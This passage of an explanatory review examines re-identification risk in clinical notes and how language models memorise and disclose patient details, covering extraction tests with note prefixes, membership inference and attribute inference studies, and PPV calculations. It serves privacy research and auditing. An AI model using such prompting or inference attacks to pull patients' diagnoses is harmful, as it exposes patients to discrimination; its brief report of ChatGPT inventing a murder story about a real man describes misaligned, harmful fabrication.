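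An average of 0.34% is also well below the limits that regulators use. The European Medicines Agency and Health Canada accept a probability of up to 9%, or about 1 in 11, for published trial reports. Jiang and colleagues reply that the acceptable level is a policy question, and that even a low probability is serious for a patient with a rare history. The average can be low even when such a patient is easy to identify, because thousands of patients in large groups of similar people outweigh one who is unique.

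Newer methods therefore estimate the group size for each document. *PrivMeSA* (2026) uses a language model to extract details such as age, vital signs and symptoms from medical messages, then counts the matching patients in a register of 205,504 emergency patients. It treats a message as re-identifiable if ten or fewer patients match. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%, so that a hospital can withhold or further redact any summary whose list is too short. These methods partly answer Ford and colleagues' objection that nobody can count matches for free text, because a program now reads the text first. The count still covers only details in the register, which would not include, for example, that a patient drives the school bus.

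### Notes that stay in a secure environment

By contrast, Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk from clinical text is "very low". Their conclusion applies to de-identified text in a secure data environment, where approved researchers can work on the data but cannot take it away. They compare this environment to a reference library rather than a lending library.

Their strongest argument is that such a facility blocks the methods that have worked elsewhere. Sweeney needed newspapers and public records, and Jiang and colleagues needed a list of patients. A researcher inside the facility cannot bring in either without approval, and so cannot match thousands of patients by computer. An intruder would have to get a project approved, complete the training, find an employer willing to sign the agreement, and then recognise people one at a time from memory. Most researchers would never read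 a patient's notes, because they run programs that turn notes into tables.

Ford and colleagues also say they know of no patient who has been re-identified or harmed through the sharing of UK health data for research, and of no such reports about MIMIC-III, which has been available to researchers for years. They weigh this very small risk against the harm to patients when research is delayed or abandoned.

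The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it seems. Yoo and colleagues point out that data agreements often forbid users to attempt re-identification, which also discourages them from reporting weaknesses. Harmed patients could rarely trace the harm to a research dataset. One of Ford's co-authors works for Akrivia Health, which their paper presents as an example of good practice.

Their estimate of a near-zero risk also depends heavily on access. It is the product of three probabilities, two of which concern missed identifiers. Those two do not protect Marsh from a researcher who grew up in Little Wexcombe and would recognise her from the bus and the brother. Her only protection is the third, the chance of getting access to the notes. It protects her well because few people from her village will ever be approved to read notes from her hospital, but she would lose that protection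 if the hospital sent the same notes to a company.

El Emam and colleagues offer a way to combine the two positions. They calculate overall risk by multiplying the chance that someone attempts to re-identify a patient by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Jiang and colleagues estimate the chance of success for an attacker who already has the notes and a patient list. Ford and colleagues argue mainly that in a secure environment almost nobody will have both. The two positions can both be right, because Jiang's New York study concerns notes that hospitals share or sell under Safe Harbor, while Ford's UK paper concerns notes that never leave the secure environment.

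The two groups recommend some of the same things. Jiang and colleagues want stricter vetting of researchers and regular audits where the risk is higher, and Ford and colleagues say nobody should rely on de-identification alone. A hospital therefore cannot cite the UK paper to justify giving scrubbed notes to a software company, and the New York study provides little information about a well-run secure environment.

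Neither paper measures the privacy risk when a developer trains a model on notes inside a secure environment and then releases its weights. The notes stay in the environment, but the patients' privacy then depends on how much of the text the model has memorised.

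## Memorisation of patient notes by language models

Researchers have used several methods to measure how much a model can reproduce of the notes it was trained on, and their results range from almost nothing to nearly a third of the notes tested. Much of the variation comes from differences in the type of model, the kind of text, and how much of each note the researchers supplied as a prompt.

### How training stores a passage

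Next-word training changes a model's weights most at words that are hard to predict, which in a patient's note are often the names, dates and unusual events. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and training pushes up that token's score with a strength proportional to 1 − p. In Ellen Marsh's summary, a model might give "bus" a probability of 0.95 and "2009", the year she got HIV, a probability of 0.02. The value of 1 − p is then 0.05 for "bus" and 0.98 for "2009", so the push is about twenty times as strong for "2009".

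One training update rarely has a lasting effect, because the same weights are also used to predict every other patient's notes, and the next patient may have had HIV since 2015. The model can fit both notes only by associating "2009" with the words around it in Marsh's note. Each repetition strengthens this association, until "2009" is the most likely continuation of her sentence while predictions elsewhere barely change.

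A language model can reproduce a passage if it gives a high probability to each correct token. For example, if a model gives a probability of 0.9 to each correct token in a 30-token passage, picking tokens at random in proportion to their probability will produce the whole passage about 4% of the time (0.9^30). Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, will produce it every time.

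*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used test for verbatim memorisation. It calls a passage extractable if a model, prompted with the tokens that preceded the passage in the training data, reproduces it exactly under greedy decoding. For Marsh, the prompt could be "She has had HIV" and the passage "since 2009, and her brother does not know". If the model wrote "for seventeen years" instead, the test would not count the passage as memorised, even though the paraphrase can disclose the same fact about her.

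An exact continuation isn't proof of memorisation either, because some text is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. The difference between the two figures is the evidence of memorisation, and a test on patient notes needs the same kind of comparison.

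### Repetition, size, passes and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues tested passages that occurred between 2 and about 900 times in the training data. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but the share they reproduced rose steadily with the number of copies.

Hospital notes seldom repeat a paragraph exactly, because a clinician who pastes yesterday's note usually changes the temperature or the date. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether such near-copies affect memorisation. They planted invented 100-token passages in the training data of four small models, together with altered copies, and measured how well an attacker could then tell which passages a model had trained on. A copy with 10 tokens changed had 60% to 65% of the effect of an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens changed had 13% to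 19%. If a patient's record contains one original line and seven lightly edited versions, the effect would be roughly that of five or six exact copies.

In these experiments, shared wording contributed much more to memorisation than shared meaning did. A doctor who rewrites the history each day therefore adds less to the risk than one who pastes and edits it. Software that deletes only exact repeats would leave the edited versions in place.

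Larger models memorise more, at least within one family of models. In the GPT-Neo family, a tenfold increase in weights raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points, in a sample that over-represented repeated text. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, found the same trend in models trained on clinical data. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) reports that memorisation fell as the training set grew in experiments with very small models. A clinic that trains on a few thousand notes may therefore expose each patient more than a large hospital would with the same model and settings.

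Extra passes over the training data increase memorisation much as extra copies of a record do. Li and colleagues at Yale fine-tuned a model on 10,000 hospital records and saved a version after each pass. The share of records from which the model reproduced a run of 30 tokens rose substantially by the third or fourth pass, while its diagnostic accuracy was still improving. Accuracy peaked at the seventh pass, when the share was 7.5%, and the share reached 11.6% by the tenth. Developers normally stop training when performance on unseen records stops improving. In this case, that would have avoided only about a third of the memorisation measured after the tenth pass.

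Training for too long may also explain why one version of PMC-LLaMA, a medical model, memorised more than another. The version its developers released reproduced 30-token runs from 18% of the exam questions used to fine-tune it. When Li and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, the figure was 3%.

Longer prompts draw out more of the text a model has memorised. Carlini and colleagues' largest model, with 6 billion weights, completed 33% of the test passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. A test that uses only short prompts may therefore find nothing in a model that has memorised a good deal. The effect also limits who can exploit the memorised text, since someone who can supply 450 tokens of a note already has much of it.

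### Useful, empty and harmful recall

A model should accurately recall drug doses and diagnostic criteria, and Li and colleagues call this beneficial memorisation. They call the recall of boilerplate, such as disclaimers and standard headings, uninformative. Harmful memorisation includes recalling patients' details and copying passages from their notes.

Researchers read 800 passages that Meditron-7B, a model trained on clinical guidelines and medical papers, had reproduced exactly. Of these, 118 contained drug information, 39 gave advice on patient care and 28 explained biomedical concepts. But of the 400 passages that came from the guidelines, 192 were the same disclaimer from a medical website.

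Training does not separate the three types, because it adjusts the weights in the same way for a drug dose, a disclaimer and Marsh's HIV status. A memorisation rate counts all three, so it does not measure how often privacy is breached. It also misses short facts, and a patient's diagnosis is usually short. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Med-Llama-3 on medical exam questions, and it reproduced 30-token runs from 4.2% of them, only slightly more than the 3.1% for a comparable model without that training. But when they deleted one of the answer options and asked for another, Med-Llama-3 supplied the deleted option word for word 15% of the time, compared with 6% for the other model.

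### Why the early tests were reassuring

The first careful tests on clinical notes used BERT. Its training software hides about 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on 1.2 million notes from MIMIC-III. Patients' names in the notes had been replaced with placeholders, so the researchers filled these with invented names.

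They then gave the model a sentence that named a patient and left the condition blank, and checked whether it favoured conditions that the patient had. For coded diagnoses, the model did worse (AUROC 0.61) than a list that ranked conditions only by how common they were in that hospital's records (AUROC 0.93).

The conclusion held when the researchers made the task easier. When they put the patient's name in front of every sentence in the notes, the AUROC was 0.62. A version trained only on sentences that stated a named patient's condition reached 0.78 for conditions extracted from the notes' text, still well below the 0.93 for the frequency list. A small classifier trained on BERT's internal representations did slightly better when the researchers left out the patient's name.

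The least clear result came from text that BERT generated, in which 23.5% of the sentences containing a patient's name also mentioned a condition that the patient had. In *Are Clinical BERT Models Privacy Preserving?*, Vakili and Dalianis (2021) used the same model with better ways of choosing words, which made the text more natural. The share rose only slightly, to between 24% and 26%, while 28% to 29% of the sentences mentioned a condition that the patient did not have. Many of the matches were trivial, because the most common conditions were vague ones such as pain, and about a tenth of the matches depended on "Max", which can be a name or an abbreviation. Vakili and Dalianis found a few passages that the model had probably memorised, but judged the risk of extraction to be small.

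Neither study provides much evidence about the generative models that hospitals now use. BERT is not designed to generate text, so the researchers had to start from a row of blanks and refill them one at a time over hundreds of rounds. A next-word model can continue a note directly because it was trained to continue text. Vakili and Dalianis regard BERT's poor writing as a privacy advantage. After fine-tuning, a BERT-type model may produce only labels, and *Exploring prompts to elicit memorization in masked language model-based named entity recognition* points out that testers then cannot prompt it for a continuation. Jagannatha and colleagues compared both types of model on clinical data and found that fill-in-the-blank models like BERT leaked less.

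BERT's small size and the writing style of the notes also made the tests easier to pass. Me-LLaMA, the medical model that Li and colleagues later tested, has 13 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the smaller version of BERT. Only about 10% of the MIMIC notes, and 0.3% of the sentences, mentioned the patient's name, so the model had little opportunity to connect a name with an illness. A model trained on a clinic's notes that all open with the patient's name and date of birth would have far more. Lehman and colleagues listed most of these limitations and advised researchers to release only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

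Even for BERT, part of the reassurance was premature. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tried to determine which notes Lehman's models had been trained on. Earlier attempts had looked only at how well the model predicted each note, which is a poor signal because a routine note is easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it. The new method compared the model with a second BERT trained on medical papers, and picked out notes that the hospital model predicted unusually well by comparison.

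The AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.90. With 10% of the other notes wrongly flagged, the new method caught 79% of the training notes and the old one caught 16%. Combining all of a patient's notes raised the AUROC to 0.99. The attacker must already hold the notes and learns only that they were in the training set, so the result doesn't contradict Lehman's finding that names and illnesses were hard to extract. But it shows that the models had retained a good deal about particular notes, which the earlier tests were too weak to detect.

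### What Me-LLaMA reproduced

Li and colleagues tested generative models on the text used for their continued pretraining. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a document and had it generate 500 more by greedy decoding. They checked whether the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens (roughly 15 to 20 words) from the rest of the document. For comparison, they ran the same test on Llama 2, the general model on which both medical models in the table are based.

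| Training text | Medical model | Share of documents, medical model | Share of documents, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital notes | Me-LLaMA-13B | 15.32% | 0.10% |
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron-7B | 10.48% | 1.23% |
| Full-text medical papers | Meditron-7B | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| Abstracts of medical papers | Meditron-7B | 0.50% | 0.51% |

The Llama 2 model had 7 billion weights and Me-LLaMA had 13 billion, so the comparison in the first row is not exact. But the difference in size cannot plausibly explain the gap between 0.10% and 15.32%, and Me-LLaMA clearly learned specific wording from the notes.

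The table also suggests that medical text is not unusually easy to memorise in general. Millions of papers and abstracts were barely memorised, while the notes and the 46,000 guidelines were memorised heavily. Repetition is a likely reason, since the guidelines contained the same disclaimer many times and some kinds of MIMIC note are almost entirely redundant.

The share of the 15.32% that concerns patients is unknown. The comparison with Llama 2 rules out matches that come from general English alone, but it can't show whether the text is a patient's story or a hospital's own template, which Llama 2 would not reproduce either. Templates tend to come at the start of a note, and with Meditron most of the matching text appeared in the first 100 tokens of output. The researchers sorted memorised passages from guidelines and papers by hand, but not those from the MIMIC notes. When they required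 a matching run of 50 tokens, Me-LLaMA's figure fell to 5.41%, compared with 0.02% for Llama 2. MIMIC is also de-identified, so even an exact copy of a note would rarely contain a patient's name.

### Ten thousand records from Yale

The study's other test on patient data used records with the identifiers left in. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights, Llama 3 and a related medical model, Med-Llama-3, on 10,000 records of people admitted through the emergency departments of the Yale New Haven Health System between 2014 and 2024. Each example gave the history of the illness and the laboratory results, and the model had to list the diagnoses. After training, Llama 3's first suggestion was correct for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%.

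The researchers then prompted the models with the opening tokens of the training records and looked for 30-token runs, as before.

| Prompt length | Llama 3, untuned | Llama 3, fine-tuned | Med-Llama-3, untuned | Med-Llama-3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 2.29% | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 100 tokens | 0.08% | 3.89% | 0.06% | 7.53% |
| 200 tokens | 0.69% | 17.26% | 1.03% | 22.27% |
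| 300 tokens | 4.17% | 23.82% | 5.18% | 25.88% |
| 500 tokens | 7.24% | 28.17% | 8.82% | 30.52% |

The range of 2% to 30% therefore covers two very different situations. With 50-token prompts, the untuned models, which had never trained on these records, reproduced nothing, so nearly all of the 2% to 5% must come from fine-tuning. With 500-token prompts, the untuned models already scored 7% to 9%. They may have been copying from the prompt, since records repeat themselves, or completing standard phrases. Subtracting those scores leaves about 21 percentage points due to fine-tuning, still a large effect. For reproduced runs of 50 tokens, the difference at the longest prompts is only three to four points.

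The long prompts also assume an unusual attacker, one who already has the first 500 tokens of Marsh's record. That person would probably know about her pneumonia and might be looking for the HIV diagnosis in the next paragraph. This could happen after a partial leak, but most people seeking her private information have no part of the record, and these figures do not measure their chances of extracting it.

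### What the reproduced identifiers were

Li and colleagues ran a detection program over 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama 3 and checked every hit against the patient's record. They found 3,192 identifiers, or about one for every three records. This total sounds worse than it is, because 2,212 of the identifiers (69%) were dates or ages, and HIPAA's Safe Harbor method allows ages up to 89. Another 79 were locations.

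The remaining 901 were names, but the study counted clinicians' names as identifiers, and its example of a reproduced name is that of a doctor signing a scan report. The published count does not separate patients from staff, and there is no matching count for the untuned model. An age that the model repeated from its prompt would also be in the patient's record, so it could pass the check without any memorisation.

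The researchers left the identifiers in the records to see what a model would retain. If a hospital removed identifiers before training, the model would memorise far fewer. With software that had a recall of 0.975, similar to the best average in the Houston test, about 80 of the 3,192 would remain if the model memorised the identifiers the software missed at the same rate.

De-identification would do less to protect the rest of the text. Li and colleagues checked 200 outputs by hand and found 128 further details they considered sensitive. Thirty were identifiers the program had missed, and 98 fell outside the standard definition.

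| Detail found by hand | Number |
|---|---|
| **Identifiers the program missed** | |
| Patient's sex | 23 |
| Date or age | 5 |
| Location | 2 |
| **Details outside the standard definition** | |
| A relative gave the medical history | 32 |
| Laboratory or other clinical findings | 29 |
| Alcohol, drug or tobacco use | 19 |
| Hospital name or location | 8 |
| Medication | 7 |
| Trauma in the family | 2 |
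| Doctor's name | 1 |

Most of the missed identifiers say only whether the patient was a man or a woman, which Safe Harbor does not require a hospital to remove. Excluding these leaves seven misses in 200 outputs. Among the other 98, a statement that "the daughter provided medical history" reveals little, but the 19 mentions of substance use could do real harm if a reader knew whose records they came from. Software that removes names and dates would leave all 19 in the training text.

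The researchers randomly chose the 200 outputs from only those that overlapped noticeably with the patient's record, so multiplying the 98 details by 50 to cover all 10,000 records would greatly overstate the total.

Other choices in the study lower the figures. The researchers did not try to attack the models, and they say that finding the worst case is work for others. Their looser measures, which accept small changes of wording, flagged up to twice as many cases in the pretraining tests. The models were also small, and if memorisation continues to rise with model size, a hospital that fine-tuned a larger model in the same way could expect more of it.

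### Whether later training erases the notes

Li and colleagues report that up to 87% of the content a model had memorised survived fine-tuning on a new task after continued pretraining. They tested Meditron-7B after further training on exam questions, using 500-token prompts from clinical guidelines, not patient notes. With 50-token prompts the figure was 72%, and for abstracts of medical papers it ranged from 50% to 76%.

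These percentages slightly understate how much memorised text the model retained after fine-tuning. Each one divides the number of passages that both versions of the model could reproduce by the number that either version could, so a passage that only the fine-tuned version could reproduce lowers the score. With the longest prompts, the fine-tuned version could still reproduce about 93% of the guideline passages that Meditron could reproduce before fine-tuning.

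During later fine-tuning, a model could forget patients' details faster than guidelines, because the guideline collection repeats some text many times and a patient's story may occur only once or twice. The details could also persist just as well as guidelines, since fine-tuning on exam questions does not train the model to forget them. Until someone repeats the test on patient notes, developers have no basis for claiming that later fine-tuning has removed patients' details.

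## What a model discloses about a named patient

A model can disclose a patient's diagnosis without copying any words from the notes, and the text it does memorise may disclose nothing. A count of copied words therefore does not show whether anyone would learn something about a patient. Suppose a developer has trained a model on the notes of a patient named Ellen Marsh, and someone types in her name and the date of her last appointment. The table gives five invented responses to this prompt.

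| Output | Copied from her notes? | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Skin: negative for rash" | Yes | Almost nothing, since thousands of charts contain the line |
| "She has had HIV since 2009" | Yes | Her HIV status |
| "Longstanding HIV, kept from her family" | No, reworded | Her HIV status, and that it is a secret |
| "Takes dolutegravir every morning" | Perhaps | Her HIV status, if the reader looks up the drug |
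| "History of depression" | No | Something false |

A test that checks only for long runs of copied words would count a page of lines like the first as a serious leak and miss the third.

### Who is reading

Dr Osei reads Marsh's HIV status in her chart, as Marsh expects, but Marsh has tried for years to keep her brother from seeing it. Helen Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) explains the difference by proposing that each social setting has norms about how information should move, and that privacy is intact as long as information moves according to those norms.

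A full description of such a movement includes the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes, such as "in confidence" or "with consent". When Dr Osei opens the chart, the hospital passes a diagnosis to Marsh's doctor, in confidence, for her treatment. If Marsh's brother gets the diagnosis from a model, the recipient is a relative and no condition applies. An output can also break the norms even when it reaches the right person. *MedPriv-Bench* (2026), a test of medical question answering, treats a private fact as misplaced if the answer did not need it.

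Nissenbaum, who does not equate privacy with secrecy, argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that medical norms protect more than the individual. Patients who fear exposure may lie to doctors or avoid them, which can also harm other people's health. For the same reason, her theory can sometimes justify overriding a patient's wishes, for example when a clinic reports an infectious disease to public health officials.

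Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, apply the theory to language models. They argue that to preserve privacy, a model must reveal secrets only in the right contexts and to the right people, which language models cannot judge. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text intended for the public, which would rule out patients' notes. That goes too far for a model that only a patient's own clinicians can query, because the hospital then decides who receives the information. The argument is much stronger for a model that anyone can download.

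*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that language-model researchers often borrow the theory's vocabulary without asking whether an information flow is appropriate. This criticism partly fits the most detailed study of disclosure by a clinical model. Ronaghi and colleagues grade attackers by what each could plausibly know, but they count any correct diagnosis as a leak, whoever receives it. A billing clerk usually sees diagnosis codes anyway, so the clerk might learn nothing new from the model.

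### What the attacker already knows

The study's model was trained for three passes on identifiable notes from about 27,000 patients at 192 small family practices. For the test, the researchers chose only patients whose records contained at least one of six sensitive entries: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder, abortion or HIV. They prompted the model with increasing amounts of information about each patient and generated one note per prompt by greedy decoding. GPT-5 judged whether each note attributed the sensitive diagnosis to the patient.

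The table gives the average AUROC over the six diagnoses. The last column subtracts the AUROC for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data.

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Average AUROC | Gain over patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | A stranger | 0.53 | 0.000 |
| The same, with the patient's name | An acquaintance | 0.57 | 0.020 |
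| The same, with part of the medication list | A pharmacist or carer | 0.59 | 0.024 |
| Name, birth date, latest visit date, doctor and practice | A relative or billing clerk | 0.74 | 0.223 |
| Appointment details and the reason for the visit | Someone with a leaked fragment of the note | 0.72 | Below 0.223 |
| The same, with the account of the illness | Someone with a longer fragment | 0.71 | Below 0.223 |

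The AUROC for HIV was 0.82 with appointment details, second only to abortion at 0.91. The researchers removed drugs for the target diagnosis from the medication lists, because a pharmacist could infer HIV from an HIV drug without a model. They also excluded patients whose leaked fragment already mentioned the diagnosis.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on this study and an earlier study of coded records, told MIT News (*MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*) that someone who must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests has little reason to attack a model for more information.

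More copying from a patient's notes did not always reveal more diagnoses. The share of each output copied from the notes was 4.8% when the model was given public facts and 85.6% when it was given the longest fragment, yet the longest fragment revealed slightly fewer diagnoses than the appointment details alone. This may be because a model given the start of a visit for knee pain will write about the knee rather than the patient's other conditions.

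The prompt's format may explain part of the jump at the fourth row. The first three prompts listed facts about the patient in a layout the model had not seen in training, while the appointment details looked just like the top of a real note. The results for strangers may therefore understate what someone familiar with a clinic's note format could learn.

### What the copied text contained

Given appointment details, the model reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's notes in 95.9% of outputs. These outputs drew on 2.81 different notes on average, so the details of one appointment could bring up text from other visits. In 28.7% of the copied passages, the model joined text from more than one note.

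Much of the copied text consisted of harmless templates, such as section headings and lists of symptoms that the patient does not have. The researchers wrote rules to recognise these templates. When they checked 200 passages by hand, the rules were right about all 100 of the templates and 94 of the 100 others. Templates made up about 87.5% of the copied tokens in the review of systems, a standard checklist of symptoms, compared with 36% overall. In the history of the illness and the past medical history, most of the copied text was specific to one patient.

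The researchers also searched the whole training set for each copied passage. They found 45% of the passages in more than one patient's notes and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. Shared passages can still disclose private information, because a stock sentence stating that a patient has type 2 diabetes reveals the diagnosis no matter how many charts contain it. Among the revealing passages that belonged to only one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes, which suggests that copying text forward from note to note made the model more likely to retain them.

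Some passages concern people other than the patient. One of the study's examples is a family history listing a father's diabetes and a relative's breast and ovarian cancer. The scoring left out diagnoses that an output attributed to relatives, so the results do not measure what the model reveals about patients' families.

### Telling a leak from a good guess

A model can name a patient's diagnosis correctly because it has memorized the patient's record or because it has learned general medical knowledge. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A good model should flag tuberculosis as a possibility if the prompt mentions weight loss and a cough. If the prompt mentions only high blood pressure and knee pain, the model should not flag it merely because this patient's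 record was in the training data.

A guess based on population patterns can look like a leak. If Marsh's doctor ran an HIV clinic, the doctor's name alone would suggest HIV for every patient there. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) re-examined several published attacks that infer a missing fact about someone in a model's training data. They found that the attacks did no better than guessing from population patterns without the model.

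To separate the two explanations, Ronaghi and colleagues assembled 400 patients for each diagnosis, in four groups of 100. Two groups had the diagnosis and two did not, and the model had trained on the notes of only one group in each pair. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. A model that was only guessing from the prompt would guess equally well for patients inside and outside the training data.

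With appointment details, the average AUROC was 0.74 for patients in the training data and about 0.52 for those outside it. The main systematic difference between the two groups was whether the model had trained on their notes, so the 0.223 gap is strong evidence that training caused the leak. The gap was wider for HIV (0.32) and abortion (0.29). There was no gap with public facts alone, so the model's few successes there came from general patterns or luck.

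The matching was weakest for HIV, because patients with HIV in the training data and those outside it had noticeably different proportions of men and women. This probably matters little, because each AUROC compares patients with and without HIV who are either all in the training data or all outside it, and the researchers had matched those patients closely on sex.

A comparison of this kind leaves out the harm from accurate guesses. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) reports that language models can accurately infer personal attributes from what people write, even after commercial tools have anonymised the text. Jayaraman and Evans had attackers pick the 100 people most likely to be Hispanic from a large dataset. Attackers who held only 50 other records from the same population were right 24% of the time without the model and 50% with full access to it. With 5,000 records, the figures were 62%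 and 64%. A model can therefore expose people who never contributed data, especially to an attacker who knows little about the population. In the family-practice study, the near-chance results outside the training data suggest that this effect was small for the diagnoses and prompts tested.

### From scores to patients

The AUROC of 0.91 for abortion covers only the 76 of 200 outputs that mentioned abortion and took a position on whether the patient had had one. It does not mean that the model exposed 91% of the patients who had had an abortion. The table shows how many patients are behind each result, calculated from the published scores and group sizes. It covers the 200 patients per diagnosis whose notes were in the training data, with appointment details as the prompt.

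| Diagnosis | AUROC | PPV | Patients who had it | Correctly exposed | Wrongly given it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.91 | 0.98 | 101 | 58 (57%) | 1 |
| HIV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 91 | 31 (34%) | 0 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.78 | 1.00 | 97 | 34 (35%) | 0 |
| PTSD | 0.68 | 0.75 | 86 | 18 (21%) | 6 |
| Anxiety | 0.67 | 0.76 | 105 | 37 (35%) | 12 |
| Depression | 0.58 | 0.67 | 94 | 22 (23%) | 11 |

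For another 18 patients with HIV, the output mentioned the virus but stated that the patient did not have it. These counts come from one output per patient, and an attacker who could try repeatedly might learn more. About 8% of the patients in the training data, or roughly 2,100 people, had an abortion recorded. If the model exposed 57% of them, someone with every patient's appointment details, such as a billing company that serves many practices, could identify about 1,200.

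The counts depend on GPT-5's reading of the outputs, and GPT-5 found diagnoses too often. A person checked 300 outputs and found that 19 of GPT-5's 51 positive verdicts were wrong, 15 of them based only on symptoms. The researchers then reviewed every verdict based only on symptoms, for all prompts, and reversed 82% of them. Four of the 33 other positive verdicts in the sample were also wrong, so some errors probably remain. These errors are unlikely to explain the HIV result, because if GPT-5 had often reported HIV when the output did not assert it, it should have done so for some patients without the virus, and it never did.

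### A perfect score for a rare diagnosis

The PPV of 1.00 for HIV comes from a test group in which the virus was about 45 times as common as in the training data as a whole. Bayes' rule gives the PPV for any prevalence:

PPV = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of patients who have HIV, d is the share of those patients whom the attack detects, and f is the share of patients without HIV whom it wrongly flags. If p is 1%, d is 60%, and f is 3%, the attack correctly flags 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 of all patients and wrongly flags 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297, so the PPV is 0.006 / 0.0357, or about 17%.

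| Patients without HIV wrongly flagged | PPV if 45% have HIV | PPV if 1% have HIV | Chance of no false claims among 109 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 17% | 4% |
| 1% | 98% | 38% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 86% | 90% |

As the last column shows, finding no false claims makes an error rate of 3% unlikely but is quite compatible with 1%. The true PPV among all the patients in the training data could therefore be below 40% or close to 90%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is under 0.1%, a study would need to test about 3,000 patients without HIV and find no false claims. The training data include more than 26,000 such patients, so a larger test is feasible.

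The assumed detection rate of 60% is also generous. It is close to the rate among patients with HIV whose outputs took a position on the diagnosis (31 of 49), but the rate among all 91 patients with HIV is 34%. Using 34% would lower the PPV at 1% prevalence to about 10% with the highest error rate in the table and 77% with the lowest.

Other research on privacy attacks has the same problem. According to *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024), many papers on membership inference measure success on balanced groups, although most of the people a real attacker considers would not be in the data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes tests in which an attack produced no false positives, so its calculated PPV was 100% however rare the true cases were. When the researchers set the attack's threshold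 as a real attacker would have to, the PPV fell.

People in the training data are not always protected by being a small share of those an attacker tests, though. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), one attack's precision stayed close to 100% even when people outside the training data outnumbered those inside it by ten to one.

Tonekaboni and colleagues measured accuracy at natural rates of illness in a model trained on coded hospital records. Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition, 162 for substance abuse and 23 for an infectious disease. These flags were correct for 72%, 58% and 41% of the patients, respectively. Some of the correct flags probably came from sound medical reasoning. In one case, the model reasonably inferred HIV from a very low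 count of a type of immune cell.

### How far the results carry

The study did not test de-identified notes. De-identification would remove most of the appointment details that worked so well as a prompt, so a model trained on them would probably reveal much less to Marsh's brother. Clues such as her job could still link a sensitive fact to her.

The researchers chose patients with sensitive diagnoses so they could study the people whom disclosure could harm most. As a result, HIV was more common in the training data than it would be on the practices' full patient lists, where the same error rate would produce a lower positive predictive value (PPV).

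The results come from one model, one collection of notes and one way of training. The researchers tested the model after continued pretraining, without the further training that turns a text-continuing model into an assistant. That further training might suppress copying, but it might also make the model more responsive to requests for private information. The researchers present their findings as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how much other models leak.

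The training record suggests another reason for caution. The average penalty on notes from patients the model had not seen rose from 0.409 after the first pass to 0.420 and then 0.447, while the penalty on the training notes fell from 0.192 to 0.112. A developer watching the penalty on unseen patients' notes would have stopped after one pass, and the model would probably have leaked less. It might still have leaked a good deal, because after that pass its penalty on the training notes was already less than half that on the unseen ones.

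### When the disclosure is false

In the family-practice test, the model wrongly attributed depression to 11 patients and anxiety to 12. False diagnoses were much more common in a study by Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model on the coded records of 228,508 hospital patients, then prompted it with just enough of a record to be unique to one patient.

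The researchers asked the model for 20 continuations per patient. It produced a depression diagnosis in 16.4% of continuations for patients in the training data who had depression, and in 16.8% for similar patients outside the training data. This gave no sign that the model had memorized individuals, although the researchers caution that a test with such short prompts cannot rule it out. For patients in the training data with no record of depression, the model produced the diagnosis in 11.0% of continuations. Since about 12% of all the patients had depression, an attacker who believed every depression diagnosis the model produced would be right only about one time in six.

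A false diagnosis from a model can do the same damage as a true one, because the reader usually cannot tell whether it is true. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) makes this point about predictions of sexual orientation and religion, which can expose people to discrimination whether or not they are right.

True details make a false claim more convincing. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT had invented a story in which Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a murderer, but had correctly named his home town. Holmen feared what would happen if the story spread there. The case involved no patient record, but a model trained on a clinic's notes could make a false diagnosis look equally credible by including the patient's real doctor and visit date.

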